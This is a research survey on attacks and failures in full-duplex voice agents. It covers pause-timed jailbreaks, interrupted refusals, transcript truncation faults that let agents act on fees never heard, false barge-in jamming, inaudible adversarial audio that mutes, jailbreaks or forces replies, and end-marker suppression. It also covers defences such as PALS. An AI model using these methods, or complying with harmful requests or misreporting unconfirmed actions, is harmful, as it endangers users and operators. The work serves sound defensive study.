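In *When Intent Arrives Late*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built LateIntent-Bench, a benchmark of 98 pairs, around such requests. Both requests in a pair open with the same ambiguous words, then one continues harmlessly and the other harmfully. The researchers inserted a silence of 0, 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds just before the two diverge and changed nothing else in the recording. They tested every version on four models, for a total of 3,136 sessions.

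They measured how often the model started speaking before the revealing words arrived. Another AI model read the agent's text and judged whether the agent had begun to help with the completed request. They used the harmless requests to check whether a model that helped less with harmful requests had become more careful or was just helping less with everything.

| Model | Pause | Spoke before the revealing words | Helped with harmful requests | Helped with harmless requests |
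|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | None | 0% | 60.2% | 99.0% |
| PersonaPlex | 1.5 s | 64.3% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Moshi | None | 4.1% | 31.6% | 61.2% |
| Moshi | 1.5 s | 35.7% | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| VoiceChat-11B | None | 0% | 3.1% | 76.5% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 1.5 s | 41.8% | 12.2% | 80.6% |
| FLM-Audio | None | 0% | 45.9% | 72.4% |
| FLM-Audio | 1.5 s | 96.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% |

The longest pause made three of the models help with harmful requests more often, by 9 to 13 percentage points, but barely changed how often they helped with harmless ones. NVIDIA's VoiceChat-11B started with by far the lowest rate, and the pause increased the number of harmful requests it helped with from 3 out of 98 to 12. FLM-Audio helped with harmful requests less often, but this reflects a general breakdown, since it almost always spoke too soon and then helped about half as often with harmless requests.

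PersonaPlex helped with 60.2% of harmful requests in LateIntent-Bench even without a pause, while its rate in DuplexJail was 6.5%, but the two studies used very different measures. In LateIntent-Bench, Xiao and colleagues counted any start on the task, including a clarifying question asked in order to proceed, because a stricter standard had produced too few successes in their pilot. In DuplexJail, Roh and colleagues required a harmful response and had told PersonaPlex to refuse dangerous requests. The LateIntent-Bench figures are best read as willingness to help, and their change between pauses is more informative than their level.

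To test whether a long silence could weaken a model's refusals wherever it falls, Xiao and colleagues moved the 1.5-second pause in 25 of the harmful requests to a point after the harmful purpose was clear.

| Model | Helped, no pause | Helped, pause before the purpose was clear | Helped, pause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 52% | 80% | 60% |
| Moshi | 36% | 48% | 44% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 4% | 20% | 8% |
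| FLM-Audio | 52% | 20% | 52% |

The position of the pause made a clear difference for every model except Moshi, though each request is worth four points and VoiceChat-11B's rise is from one request to five. The paper also stresses that the later pause produced no extra early replies. This was almost guaranteed, because the recordings were identical up to the revealing words and the models couldn't react to the later pause before reaching it.

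It is unclear whether speaking early causes the harm. With a pause of half a second, PersonaPlex spoke too soon in 33.2% of sessions and Moshi in 25.0%, but neither helped with harmful requests more often. The published results don't separate the sessions in which a model spoke early from those in which it waited. An attacker would need a pause of a second or more to gain much, and on the evidence so far the gain is smaller than that from DuplexJail's best prompt.

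### Training a model to converse smoothly

Developers want full-duplex models that wait through pauses, answer promptly and give way when interrupted. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Moshi and PersonaPlex to do this. They took short segments from recorded human conversations and rewarded the models for good timing in pauses, turn changes, backchannels and interruptions. They also rewarded sensible content so that the answers wouldn't deteriorate.

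One version of each model was trained on Fisher, a collection of telephone calls, and another on Seamless Interaction, a 4,000-hour collection of two-person conversations. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime then held spoken conversations with every version, and in some of them it repeatedly pressed for something hazardous. An AI judge scored how well each version recognised the danger and held its position, with higher scores for safer behaviour.

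| Model | Before training | Trained on Fisher | Trained on Seamless Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.28 |

Only PersonaPlex trained on Fisher became less safe, and the drop was modest. Ohashi and colleagues attribute it to the friendly, cooperative style of the calls, but they didn't test this explanation directly, for example by removing the most agreeable calls from the training data. In the example they publish, the trained model responds to a harmful request with fragments such as "Yeah" and other signs of agreement. The original PersonaPlex hadn't refused that request either, so the example shows a change in manner more than a lost refusal.

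The version trained on Seamless Interaction appears safe by this measure, with almost the same score as the original PersonaPlex. It is one of two trained models listed in Kyutai's release documentation, *moshika-rl-seamless*, and DuplexJail tested it under the name PersonaPlex-RL. In those tests, it gave more harmful responses than the original with all three prompts, at every moment tested and on both sets of requests. It also gave more with no prompt, by about three to four points.

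Training may have made PersonaPlex more vulnerable to hostile interruptions by making it respond to all interruptions more reliably. In Ohashi and colleagues' tests, it responded to 94.0% of interruptions before training and 99.5% afterwards, and did so slightly faster. But the trained model, PersonaPlex-RL, was also more vulnerable when the hostile prompt came as an ordinary follow-up, which suggests that the training made it more compliant in general as well as easier to interrupt. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

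Ohashi and colleagues suggest rewarding safe behaviour during the same training, but they haven't tried it yet. The reward would need to cover interrupted refusals and requests revealed late, because a model that holds its position through a whole conversation with GPT-Realtime can still give way to a few words spoken one second after a request.

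## What does an interruption do to the agent's memory and pending actions?

When an interruption stops an agent mid-sentence, the agent's record of the conversation may still contain the whole sentence, and a booking or payment it has started may still go through. The agent can then act on terms its user never heard, or finish a task its user tried to stop.

No published work appears to demonstrate an attack that exploits either problem. The possible attacks described here are inferences from developers' documentation, accidental faults and tests with cooperative users. The closest demonstrated attack is interrupting a refusal, which changes what the agent says next but not its record of what it has already said.

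### Generated, played and heard speech

Speech models often generate audio faster than a loudspeaker plays it, as OpenAI documents for its Realtime API, and the unplayed audio waits in a buffer. In *Livekit interrupt logic*, a post on LiveKit's community forum, a developer compared the audio that Google's Gemini had sent with a recording of the call. Gemini's sentence continued well past the word at which the caller interrupted, but the caller never heard the rest.

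After a barge-in, what the model generated, what the loudspeaker played and what the user heard can all differ. Software can measure the first two but not what the user heard, because the user may have been talking or another noise may have drowned out the agent.

Suppose the clinic's agent replies, "I can move you to Friday, but there's a forty-dollar fee for late changes. Shall I go ahead?" The agent generates this reply in one second, but it takes six seconds to play. The fee warning would start two seconds into playback.

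| Time | What happens | Generated so far | Played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | The model finishes generating | The whole reply | "I can move" |
| 1.8 s | A bystander speaks | The whole reply | "I can move you to" |
| 2.0 s | Playback stops | The whole reply | "I can move you to Friday" |
| 3.0 s | The caller says "yes" | The whole reply | "I can move you to Friday" |

The caller has agreed only to Friday. But if the agent's history still contains the whole reply, the "yes" comes after a fee warning and a request for consent, so charging forty dollars looks justified. The error is entirely in the history, since the speech recogniser and the language model have both worked correctly.

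A bystander who wanted the caller to accept the fee, such as a salesperson on commission, would only have to speak just before the warning. A hostile user could also talk over every warning and later dispute the charge. If the developer kept no record of playback, it would be hard to show what the user could have heard.

### Cutting the history back

The remedy is to remove the unplayed part of the reply from the history, which developers call truncation. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes how this works when an application handles its own playback:

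1. The server detects speech, cancels the reply in progress and notifies the application.
2. The application stops playback and notes how much of the reply it has played.
3. The application sends that position to the server, which removes the audio after it.

In the clinic example, the application should report 2,000 ms. The fee warning stays in the history if the application skips the last step, or if it reports 6,000 ms because it counted the audio it had received instead of the audio it had played. On phone connections and on WebRTC, a standard for live audio in browsers, OpenAI's server tracks playback and truncates the reply itself.

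Text is harder to cut than audio because the model can't align its transcript exactly with the sound. OpenAI's server removes the text for the unplayed portion but doesn't supply a corrected transcript of what remains. Microsoft documents the same command and explains that deleting the text prevents the model's context from containing words the user doesn't know about. An application that had already saved the original transcript would still have the whole fee warning in its log, which could mislead anyone investigating a complaint.

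Google's Live API uses a different cutoff. When it detects an interruption, it keeps in the session history whatever it has already sent to the application, which is supposed to stop playback and clear its queue. If the server had sent all six seconds of the clinic's reply by then, the history would include the fee warning that the application had just discarded. A developer could add a message to the session explaining where playback stopped.

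OpenAI advises developers using GPT-Live to track the transcript, the played audio and the progress of background tasks separately. If a developer instructs the model to read out a disclosure, the server's acknowledgement of that instruction doesn't confirm that the model spoke it, so developers should check both the wording and the playback before marking the disclosure as delivered. If they need exact wording and a known finishing time, OpenAI recommends playing a recording.

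Truncation can't help if the agent plays the whole warning while a passing lorry drowns it out. The records of what the agent generated and what it played then match, but both wrongly imply that the caller heard the warning.

### When truncation fails

Developers have seen interrupted agents skip information that the user never heard. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes telling an agent to give three facts and to continue until it had given them all. The developer interrupted just as the agent was about to give the first. The agent replied "As I was saying" and went straight to the third. Its transcript included the first two facts, although the developer had heard neither.

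The developer's application had sent the truncation command, but the transcripts often kept 5 to 10 seconds of speech that the user hadn't heard. Another user asked the agent to count to 50, interrupted at 5 and asked how far it had counted. The agent gave a number in the 20s or 30s.

These informal tests show that an agent can treat unheard speech as delivered even when the application asks the server to remove it. They don't show how often current models make this mistake, and at least some of the tests used the older GPT-4o realtime model. The first developer noticed an improvement within weeks, though others continued to report the problem.

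### What happens to a tool call already under way

An interruption can also arrive after the agent has sent a request to outside software. Depending on the system, the request may be cancelled, completed without the user knowing, or carried out twice.

Google's Live API discards pending tool calls and sends the application a list of their identifiers. pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, the reference page for a Google software kit, says this notice means that the application should not have executed the calls and should cancel them. The application may try to undo any effects the calls have already had, but it may be impossible to reverse a payment.

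This default could let a bystander block an action that the caller wants. If a noise interrupts the agent while a booking is pending, the server may cancel the booking even though the caller hasn't changed their mind. The danger is greater if the agent has already announced success, because the caller would then leave believing in a booking that doesn't exist. Picovoice's *Common Failure Modes in Voice Agents* attributes such premature announcements to models describing the planned action instead of what the outside software has confirmed.

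GPT-Live, by contrast, keeps background work running when a user interrupts its speech, according to OpenAI's guide to delegated tasks. InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI separated tool use from live speech so that slow outside services wouldn't hold up the conversation. A user who says "stop" may therefore silence the agent while a payment continues. The application has to cancel the payment separately, and it should confirm that the cancellation worked before the agent tells the user.

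An interruption can also keep the caller from learning that an action is complete. If someone interrupts "You're booked for Friday", the booking exists but the caller may not know it. If they ask again, an application that doesn't check for the first booking could make a second. OpenAI advises developers to check whether an action has already happened before retrying it, and to ignore the result of a request that the user has since changed. Repeated tool calls can also occur without an interruption. In *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, a developer reported that Google's model sometimes issued the same call twice within one turn.

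### Tool calls inside a full-duplex design

*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* gives a more detailed view of the period in which a correction can arrive too late. Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA built a speech model that listens and talks, and connected it to a text model that calls the tools. A request passes between them as follows:

1. The speech model emits a special token to signal that the request needs a tool.
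2. It says a short phrase such as "Let me pull that up", which takes about a second and gives speech recognition time to finish.
3. The software sends the user's transcript to the text model and keeps the speech model silent while the tools run.
4. The software inserts the text model's answer into the speech model's context, and the speech model repeats it aloud.

The short phrase started 0.7 to 0.8 seconds after the user stopped speaking, so the system sent the transcript to the text model about a second later. A correction that came after that would not be included in the call already under way. Across all turns, including those without tools, the median wait for a full answer was 2.8 to 3.1 seconds.

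The text model keeps its own history. If someone interrupts the speech model while it repeats an answer from the text model, the text model's history may still contain the full answer. Truncating only the speech model's history would leave the two models with different records of what the user has heard.

Hu and colleagues report no test in which a user interrupts during a tool call. In their training examples, the user was silent while the software inserted the answer. In a general test of interruptions, the speech model responded to 89.5% of them, while a version trained without tool calls responded to 95.5% but more slowly. That test doesn't show whether the text model would cancel or repeat an action.

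### EchoChain: losing track of the task

Even with an accurate history, an agent can fail to use the information in an interruption. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 conversations in which a simulated user interrupted with new information, such as a lower budget. Each interruption came at a fixed delay after the agent began speaking. Human reviewers wrote a checklist for each conversation, and a reply passed only if it met every item.

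Modi and colleagues sorted the failures caused by interruptions into three types. In "contextual inertia", the agent carries on with its old plan. One agent acknowledged that the user wanted to avoid caffeine and then recommended a caffeinated drink. In "interruption amnesia", the agent forgets an earlier requirement, such as giving times in two time zones. In "objective displacement", the agent answers the interruption and abandons the original task.

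| System | Kept the old plan | Forgot earlier context | Lost the goal | Other failure | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 | 48.5% |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 | 45.0% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 | 26.5% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 | 16.5% |

No system passed half the cases, but the systems met 65% to 86% of the individual checklist items, so many failed replies were partly right. In the clinic example, the agent could get the date and the doctor right but fail to account for the caller's refusal to pay a fee.

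To estimate how much the interruption contributed to failures, the team took 48 conversations and gave all four systems the same new information after they had finished speaking. Failures fell from 92 to 55, or 40%. This drop probably overstates the interruption's effect, because a conversation entered the benchmark only if an automatic check had flagged at least one system's interrupted reply as a failure. Modi (2026), in *Introducing EchoChain*, likewise describes the comparison as a replay of failed conversations. Some of the failed replies might have improved on a second attempt even with the interruption. Because of this selection, the pass rates also don't measure how often these systems fail in ordinary conversations.

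The EchoChain benchmark tested neither hostile interruptions nor real actions. Reviewers rejected conversations with adversarial wording, and the simulated users' instructions ruled out purchases and bookings. An attacker might be able to interrupt an agent so that it forgets a spending limit, but EchoChain did not test this.

The systems also predate GPT-Live and Gemini 3.8 Live. Labelbox, the company behind the benchmark, last updated its *EchoChain* (2026) leaderboard on 10 March 2026, and the leaderboard lists no scores for newer systems. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Live-1 scored 97.3% for conversational dynamics and Grok Voice 3.0 scored 97.0%. Those scores come from Full-Duplex-Bench, which, according to Modi and colleagues, tests when a model yields and resumes but not whether its next answer takes account of the interruption.

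### What happens in long sessions

Some full-duplex models deteriorate during a long conversation even if nobody interrupts them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in 90 simulated conversations each, with a target length of ten minutes. The simulated user always waited for the model to finish. A session ended if the model failed to answer three times in a row.

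Moshi failed to answer in time in 12.7% of cases during the eighth minute and 70.2% during the ninth. By ten minutes, 96.7% of its sessions had ended early. MiniCPM-o 4.5 also slowed down and often stopped responding, but its answers stayed mostly sensible in the sessions that continued.

PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat kept talking, but their answers became incoherent. A language model rated the quality of their answers on a five-point scale. PersonaPlex's average fell from 4.90 in the first minute to 1.08 in the last, and Raon-SpeechChat's fell from 4.62 to 1.03. By then, the speech barely matched the text that the models were generating alongside it, so a log of that text would be a poor record of what the user heard.

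A hostile caller might only need to keep one of these models talking for ten minutes before making their real request. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the models' refusals or tool calls also deteriorated. They reduced the decline in content and voice by 71% to 96% in three models by training each one to behave in long conversations as it does in short ones and by compressing the older parts of its history. The improvement lasted through 20-minute conversations.

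Commercial systems limit the length of the history in other ways. *Manage sessions for the Live API*, from Google's app-development platform Firebase, gives a default limit of about 15 minutes for audio-only sessions and warns that a model may hallucinate or slow down if the history exceeds its limit. GPT-Live summarises older conversation in the background. When the history fills more than 90% of the available space, a replacement voice engine takes over with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation, out of a maximum of 128,000.

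The summary may leave out details, so OpenAI advises developers to store confirmed actions and the current state of each task in their own application. Otherwise, a caller's refusal to pay a fee could be lost in a long conversation. If truncation had failed earlier, the summary could also wrongly record that the caller accepted the fee, and the model would no longer have the audio that shows the mistake.

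## Can an attacker silence an agent or keep it from finishing?

A voice agent can become useless to a caller even if it never says anything wrong. If a noise stops the clinic's agent each time it begins to list Thursday's open appointments, the caller never learns what they are. If the agent's reply ends in a minute of silence that still counts as its turn, the caller may wait for nothing. Both faults occur after the agent has started talking, unlike wake-word jamming, which keeps a conversation from starting.

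### Sounds that make the agent stop

The simplest attack is to cause false stops, or false barge-ins, on purpose. No published study appears to have done this, but several have measured how often false stops happen by accident. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* tested three agents that bargained over freight rates. Once an agent had spoken for one second without a pause, a program played a recorded backchannel such as "ajá" or "sí". At other moments it played nothing, to measure how often the agent paused by itself.

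| Agent | Stopped at a backchannel | Stopped with nobody speaking | Median pause after a backchannel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 26 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 2.1 s |
| LiveKit | 21 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 3.3 s |
| GPT-Live | 20 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 1.2 s |

Pipecat and LiveKit stopped at nearly every backchannel and never without one. GPT-Live's result is harder to interpret because it often paused when nobody had spoken. Its pause rates with and without a backchannel didn't differ statistically significantly, and the pauses were about as long in both cases.

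LiveKit built its interruption model to prevent such stops and enables it by default for agents on its cloud service. The model may not have been running in the study, though, because the study describes the interruption rule in use as half a second of detected speech.

An attacker could play "mm-hm" each time a Pipecat agent has spoken for a second. In the study, Pipecat typically took 0.3 seconds to stop for a real interruption. If it stopped as fast for each "mm-hm" and then paused for the median time, it would speak for about 1.3 of every 3.5 seconds. It might also never finish its message, because it resumed the interrupted sentence in only 5 of 26 cases. In 10 cases it treated the backchannel as the caller's answer.

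An "ok" spoken over the agent led it to register an agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls. In one Pipecat call, the carrier had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent had just begun a lower offer when the "ok" cut it off, and it registered a deal at 16,500. The agent's log contained its whole message, including a closing question that the carrier never heard, so the "ok" looked like a reply to that question. These tests used only the carrier's voice, but neither framework's default rule checks who is speaking, so a bystander's "ok" could probably have the same effect.

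Commercial agents vary widely in which of a caller's sounds they ignore. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on customer service calls with simulated callers who coughed, murmured acknowledgements and spoke to other people.

| Agent | Ignored backchannels | Ignored coughs and sneezes | Ignored speech meant for someone else | Stopped within 2 s for a real interruption |
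|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 85% | 34% | 45% | 56% |
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | 93% | 58% | 21% | 75% |

OpenAI's agent stopped for every real interruption but also reacted to nearly everything else. The other two ignored most backchannels but talked through many real interruptions, so an agent that resists accidental interruptions may also be hard to silence deliberately. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) describes a full-duplex model, one version of which, after training, rightly kept talking when the user said "oh yes" but never stopped for a follow-up question.

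These disturbances can also affect whether the agent finishes its task. When Ray and colleagues added interruptions and incidental sounds to otherwise clean calls, the share of retail tasks completed fell from 71% to 57% for OpenAI's agent and from 45% to 33% for Google's, but rose slightly for xAI's, from 48% to 52%. All three agents predate GPT-Live and Gemini 3.8 Live.

### Filtering out everyone but the caller

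A developer can clean the sound before it reaches the detector, but the choice of filter matters. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) ran LiveKit agents in simulated phone calls with babble, street noise, music or a second voice in the background. Zolkepli counted a pause as false if the caller hadn't spoken in the previous two seconds. LiveKit's detector keeps registering speech for a while after a sound ends, so about a tenth of a second of noise was enough to pause the agent despite the half-second rule.

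The table gives false pauses per minute of the agent's speech. A voice isolator is a model designed to keep only the caller's voice.

| Filter | All conditions | With a second voice, after the caller had first spoken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 9.35 |
| GTCRN, a noise suppressor | 5.33 | 10.22 |
| RE-USE, NVIDIA's speech enhancer | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| Zolkepli's voice isolator | 1.05 | 2.53 |
| The isolator trained further, with a gate that opens for the caller | 0.54 | 0.85 |

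The agent paused about once for every six seconds of its own speech when there was a second voice and no filter. The noise suppressor made this worse, probably because the detector recognizes a voice as speech more easily once background noise is removed. The gated isolator worked best, but with it the detector missed 2.7% of the caller's turns, compared with 0.4% without a filter.

In these tests, the background was never louder than the caller, but an attacker could turn up a loudspeaker. An attacker might also make the isolator treat the wrong voice as the caller's. The isolator takes its sample of the caller's voice from the loudest three seconds of audio so far, which may come from a television or another person if the caller hasn't spoken yet. The agent's greeting made up 11% of its speech but accounted for 48% to 78% of the false pauses when the isolators were in use. In 67 of 608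 development calls, the caller supplied less than a quarter of the final voice sample, even though nobody was trying to interfere.

*FireRedChat* reports a similar gain from its detector tuned to the user's voice. Other sounds falsely interrupted it in 10.2% of cases, compared with 33.4% for LiveKit and 78.1% for TEN, another open framework. It took 170 ms to catch 90% of real interruptions, compared with 140 ms for LiveKit and 90 ms for TEN.

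### Muting a model with changes nobody should hear

People can hear a false barge-in and may find its source. Shamsaie and Modarressi instead altered the user's audio in ways that people shouldn't be able to hear. They attacked a full-duplex agent modelled on Moshi, to which they had white-box access.

The attack relies on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in time and pitch. A hearing model from the MPEG-1 audio standard estimates how much extra energy the user's speech would hide at each moment and frequency. The attacker's added sound has to stay within this limit everywhere:

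E(t, f) ≤ η² × θ(t, f)

E is the energy of the added sound at time t and frequency f, θ is the estimated maximum energy that the speech would hide there, and η sets the attacker's limit as a multiple of θ. When η is 1, which the paper writes as 0 decibels, the added sound may have as much energy as θ. At −20 decibels, it may have at most a hundredth of that. The paper calculates θ and reports no listening test.

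Within this limit, the attacker pursued one of three goals. To mute the agent, the attacker shaped the added sound to make the agent as likely as possible to output the code for a natural pause at each step. The attack counted as a success if the agent was active in less than 5% of frames over ten seconds, or less than half a second of sound.

A forced reply makes the agent give an answer the attacker chose in advance. For the jailbreak, the attacker put a reusable three-second sound before harmful requests to push the agent towards starting its reply by agreeing to help.

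At the full allowance, with the audio fed in as a file, the attacks forced the chosen reply in 91.7% of trials, muted the agent in 88.4% and jailbroke it in 76.2%. The researchers also simulated playing the forced-reply attack in rooms, where it succeeded 52.8% of the time in a small room, 46.3% in a medium room and 29.4% in a medium room with people talking in the background. They give no such figures for muting, so it is unknown how well that attack would work through a loudspeaker.

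The attacks require white-box access, which rules out most commercial agents as direct targets. The researchers also tailored the forced-reply and mute attacks to existing recordings, and a bystander can't compute a matching sound for words the user hasn't spoken yet. These two attacks are more plausible if the attacker can alter a recording before the agent receives it. The jailbreak sound is more flexible because it works with many requests.

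Full-duplex models also fall silent in long sessions without an attacker. Kim and colleagues report silences of at least two minutes in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026). Shamsaie and Modarressi don't report how often their agent stayed quiet for ten seconds without an attack. But natural silence probably explains little of the 88.4%, because the rate fell to 11.2% after they trained the agent to resist.

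### Training the agent to resist

The defence, psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing or PALS, exposes the agent to carefully shaped noise during training. It works as follows:

1. The training software adds noise to the user's audio, shaped by the same hearing limit that constrains the attacker.
2. The codec, which turns sound into codes for the model, converts the audio into an internal representation. The software adds more noise there, mostly in the directions in which that representation normally varies.
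3. The codec turns the result into ordinary codes, so the model receives input in its usual form.
4. The software compares the model's predictions for the clean and noisy versions, and training penalises any difference.

The idea is that a model whose predictions barely change under this noise should also be harder to steer with hidden sound. The table compares PALS with other defences against an attacker who knew which defence was in use.

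| Defence | Forced reply | Muted | Jailbreak | Forced reply, simulated medium room | Speech quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 46.3% | 3.91 |
| Training with plain random noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 21.7% | 3.78 |
| Cleaning the audio first | 53.7% | 49.2% | 44.6% | 18.9% | 3.84 |
| Averaging over noisy copies of the input | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 3.62 |
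| Training on attack examples | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 3.70 |
| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 3.82 |

PALS lowered the speech quality score by 2.3% and raised the word error rate from 7.4% to 7.7%. It increased training time by about 40% but added no overhead when running the agent. Training on attack examples took more than three times as long as ordinary training.

Forced replies succeeded 8.3% of the time with shaped noise and 13.6% with equal noise in every direction inside the codec. Leaving out the noise in the user's audio raised the rate to 14.9%. Muting remained the most successful of the three attacks against PALS, succeeding in about one trial in nine.

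### Why the guarantee covers only weaker changes

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee, but only for a separate version of the agent. To decide on the broad kind of reply, though not its exact words, this version adds random noise to the codec's representation 1,000 times and takes the most common outcome. If that outcome wins by a large enough margin, a theorem shows that no change below a certain size can overturn it.

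The size of change the guarantee covers depends on how much noise the system adds and how sure it can be of the margin. Even if all 1,000 draws agree, the system can't conclude that the outcome would win every time, so at the noise level used, the guarantee covers a change of at most 0.616 in the codec's internal units. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that a change of this size corresponds to added sound at about −26 decibels.

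The attacks ranged from −20 to 0 decibels. The weakest was allowed about four times the energy that the guarantee covers, and the strongest about 400 times. More noise would extend the guarantee, but speech quality fell as the researchers added more noise in training. The low attack success rates in the table are therefore experimental results for the version without a guarantee, and a better attack could raise them.

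### Forcing or suppressing the signal to stop

Many speech models produce tokens one at a time until they produce a marker that ends the output. An attacker can silence such a model by making it produce the marker early, or keep it running by suppressing the marker.

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, stops transcribing when it produces an end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to find a 0.64-second sound for each of eight versions of Whisper that worked like this marker. When they added the sound to the start of a speech recording, Whisper returned an empty transcript more than 97% of the time. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The few recordings that still produced text were mostly much longer than average.

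A cascaded agent could be vulnerable to the attack in the Whisper study, although that study involved no conversation. The agent's detector would register the user's voice, but its recogniser would return no text. LiveKit can resume a reply when no transcript follows an interruption, so if the attack suppressed the transcript of "stop", the agent could treat the interruption as a false alarm and keep talking, even if its rules required it to obey the word.

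Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, tried to keep a model from ending its reply. With white-box access, they made small changes to a spoken request that lowered the chance of the model producing its end marker at each step. They changed only the parts of the recording that contained speech, where the changes were harder to notice. They counted an attack as successful if the reply reached a cap of 1,024 tokens.

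| Model | Average reply to the original recording | Average reply to the altered recording | Altered recordings whose replies reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 tokens | 942 tokens | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 tokens | 920 tokens | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 187 tokens | 913 tokens | 83% |

Random noise never made a reply reach the cap. When Cheng and colleagues removed the part of the method that directly suppresses the end marker, the success rate fell from 84% to 12%.

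The text of the attacked models' replies stayed close to the original, but the audio consisted of fragments of speech separated by long silences. This finding can't apply to Qwen2-Audio if it answers only in text, as *FireRedChat* describes models of its type. With the other two models, a user would hear roughly the right answer with long gaps.

The greater harm falls on whoever pays for the computing, since replies were more than four times as long. Peak memory use rose by only 21% for LFM2.5-Audio and 8% for Fun-Audio-Chat, so the main burden is how long each request occupies the machine. An attacker who sent many such requests could slow the service for everyone else.

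The altered recordings succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time on a model other than the one they were made for. MP3 compression also weakened them, so they might not work over an ordinary call, which usually compresses speech too. Cheng and colleagues caution that an attacker could account for compression when designing the changes.

### Would a time limit or an interruption end it?

A length limit does end the reply, as the 1,024-token cap did in the experiments. The researchers chose that cap because their computing resources were limited, so nobody knows how long the replies would have run without it. At Moshi's pace of 80 ms per step, 1,024 steps would take about 82 seconds, and 200 steps would take 16 seconds.

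A low cap would also cut off legitimate long answers. A developer could instead limit the total silence within a reply, because silence makes up most of the excess. A timer for unbroken silence might not work well, since each fragment of speech would restart it.

A limit on silence alone wouldn't stop an attacker from using up computing time with real speech. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks that use requests worded to draw out very long answers. Replies to the spoken versions reached the cap 29% to 48% of the time. An attacker can word a request this way without access to the model's parameters, so an overall cap is still useful.

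Barge-in would probably help a user stuck in one of these silences. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) compares two ways of stopping a speech generator once the system has detected an interruption. The generator usually fell silent when it received a signal it had been trained to respond to, but forcing silence from outside the model was stricter and let less leftover speech through. An application that controls playback therefore doesn't have to rely on a manipulated model to stop itself.

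Stopping playback doesn't save computing time unless the application also cancels generation on the server. Models often generate audio faster than it plays, so the server may have done much of the computation before the user interrupts. A hostile user trying to waste resources has no reason to interrupt. Barge-in can also fail. In tests by Ray and colleagues, Google's agent kept talking through 44% of real interruptions.

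Cheng and colleagues gave each of the three models a finished recording and got back one reply, so they didn't test any of this in a live conversation, where a user could interrupt. LFM2.5-Audio's developers designed it for real-time speech, but the paper doesn't describe any of the models as full-duplex.

The attack may not transfer directly to a full-duplex model. Moshi produces output even when it is quiet, so an attacker can't make it run longer by suppressing an end-of-reply marker and would have to make it keep talking when it should yield. Systems with an explicit marker for yielding the floor, such as the one in *An LLM Is All You Need*, are more like the attack's original targets. But the rules that already restrict such a system's next token could also force it to yield after a set time, however unlikely the model considered the marker.

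## What rules for taking turns would resist attack?

A common type of turn-taking policy assigns a penalty to each kind of error and chooses the action with the lower expected penalty. This works for natural pauses, but an attacker can feed the agent misleading sound, so a resistant policy also has to limit the damage a wrong decision can do.

### Weighing an early reply against a late one

Let p be the probability that the user has finished speaking. An agent that replies now cuts the user off with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_cut. If it waits, it leaves a needless silence with probability p, at a cost of C_wait. Replying has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_cut is less than p × C_wait, which rearranges to:

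p > C_cut / (C_cut + C_wait)

If C_wait is 1 and C_cut is 4, the agent should reply once p exceeds 0.80. If cutting in were much worse, with C_cut at 99, the threshold would rise to 0.99.

The probability p that the user has finished rises as silence continues. Suppose that p is 0.5 right after "Pay Anna fifty", and that pauses within a turn follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 ms, so that short pauses are common and long ones rare. After t milliseconds of silence, p is 1 / (1 + e^(−t/500)), which passes 0.80 at 693 ms and 0.99 at about 2.3 seconds. The user in the payment example says "no, fifteen" after 700 ms. An agent that acts when p reaches 0.80 sends the wrong amount 7 ms before the correction, while one that waits for 0.99 hears the correction first.

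Raux and Eskenazi used a fuller version of this rule in a public telephone service for bus times (*A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, 2009). They estimated p from the caller's words, the kind of question the system had just asked and the length of the silence, and they increased the penalty for waiting as the pause went on. In a ten-day live test, the average wait was 193 ms shorter than with a fixed threshold of 555 ms. The system also cut callers off slightly less often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

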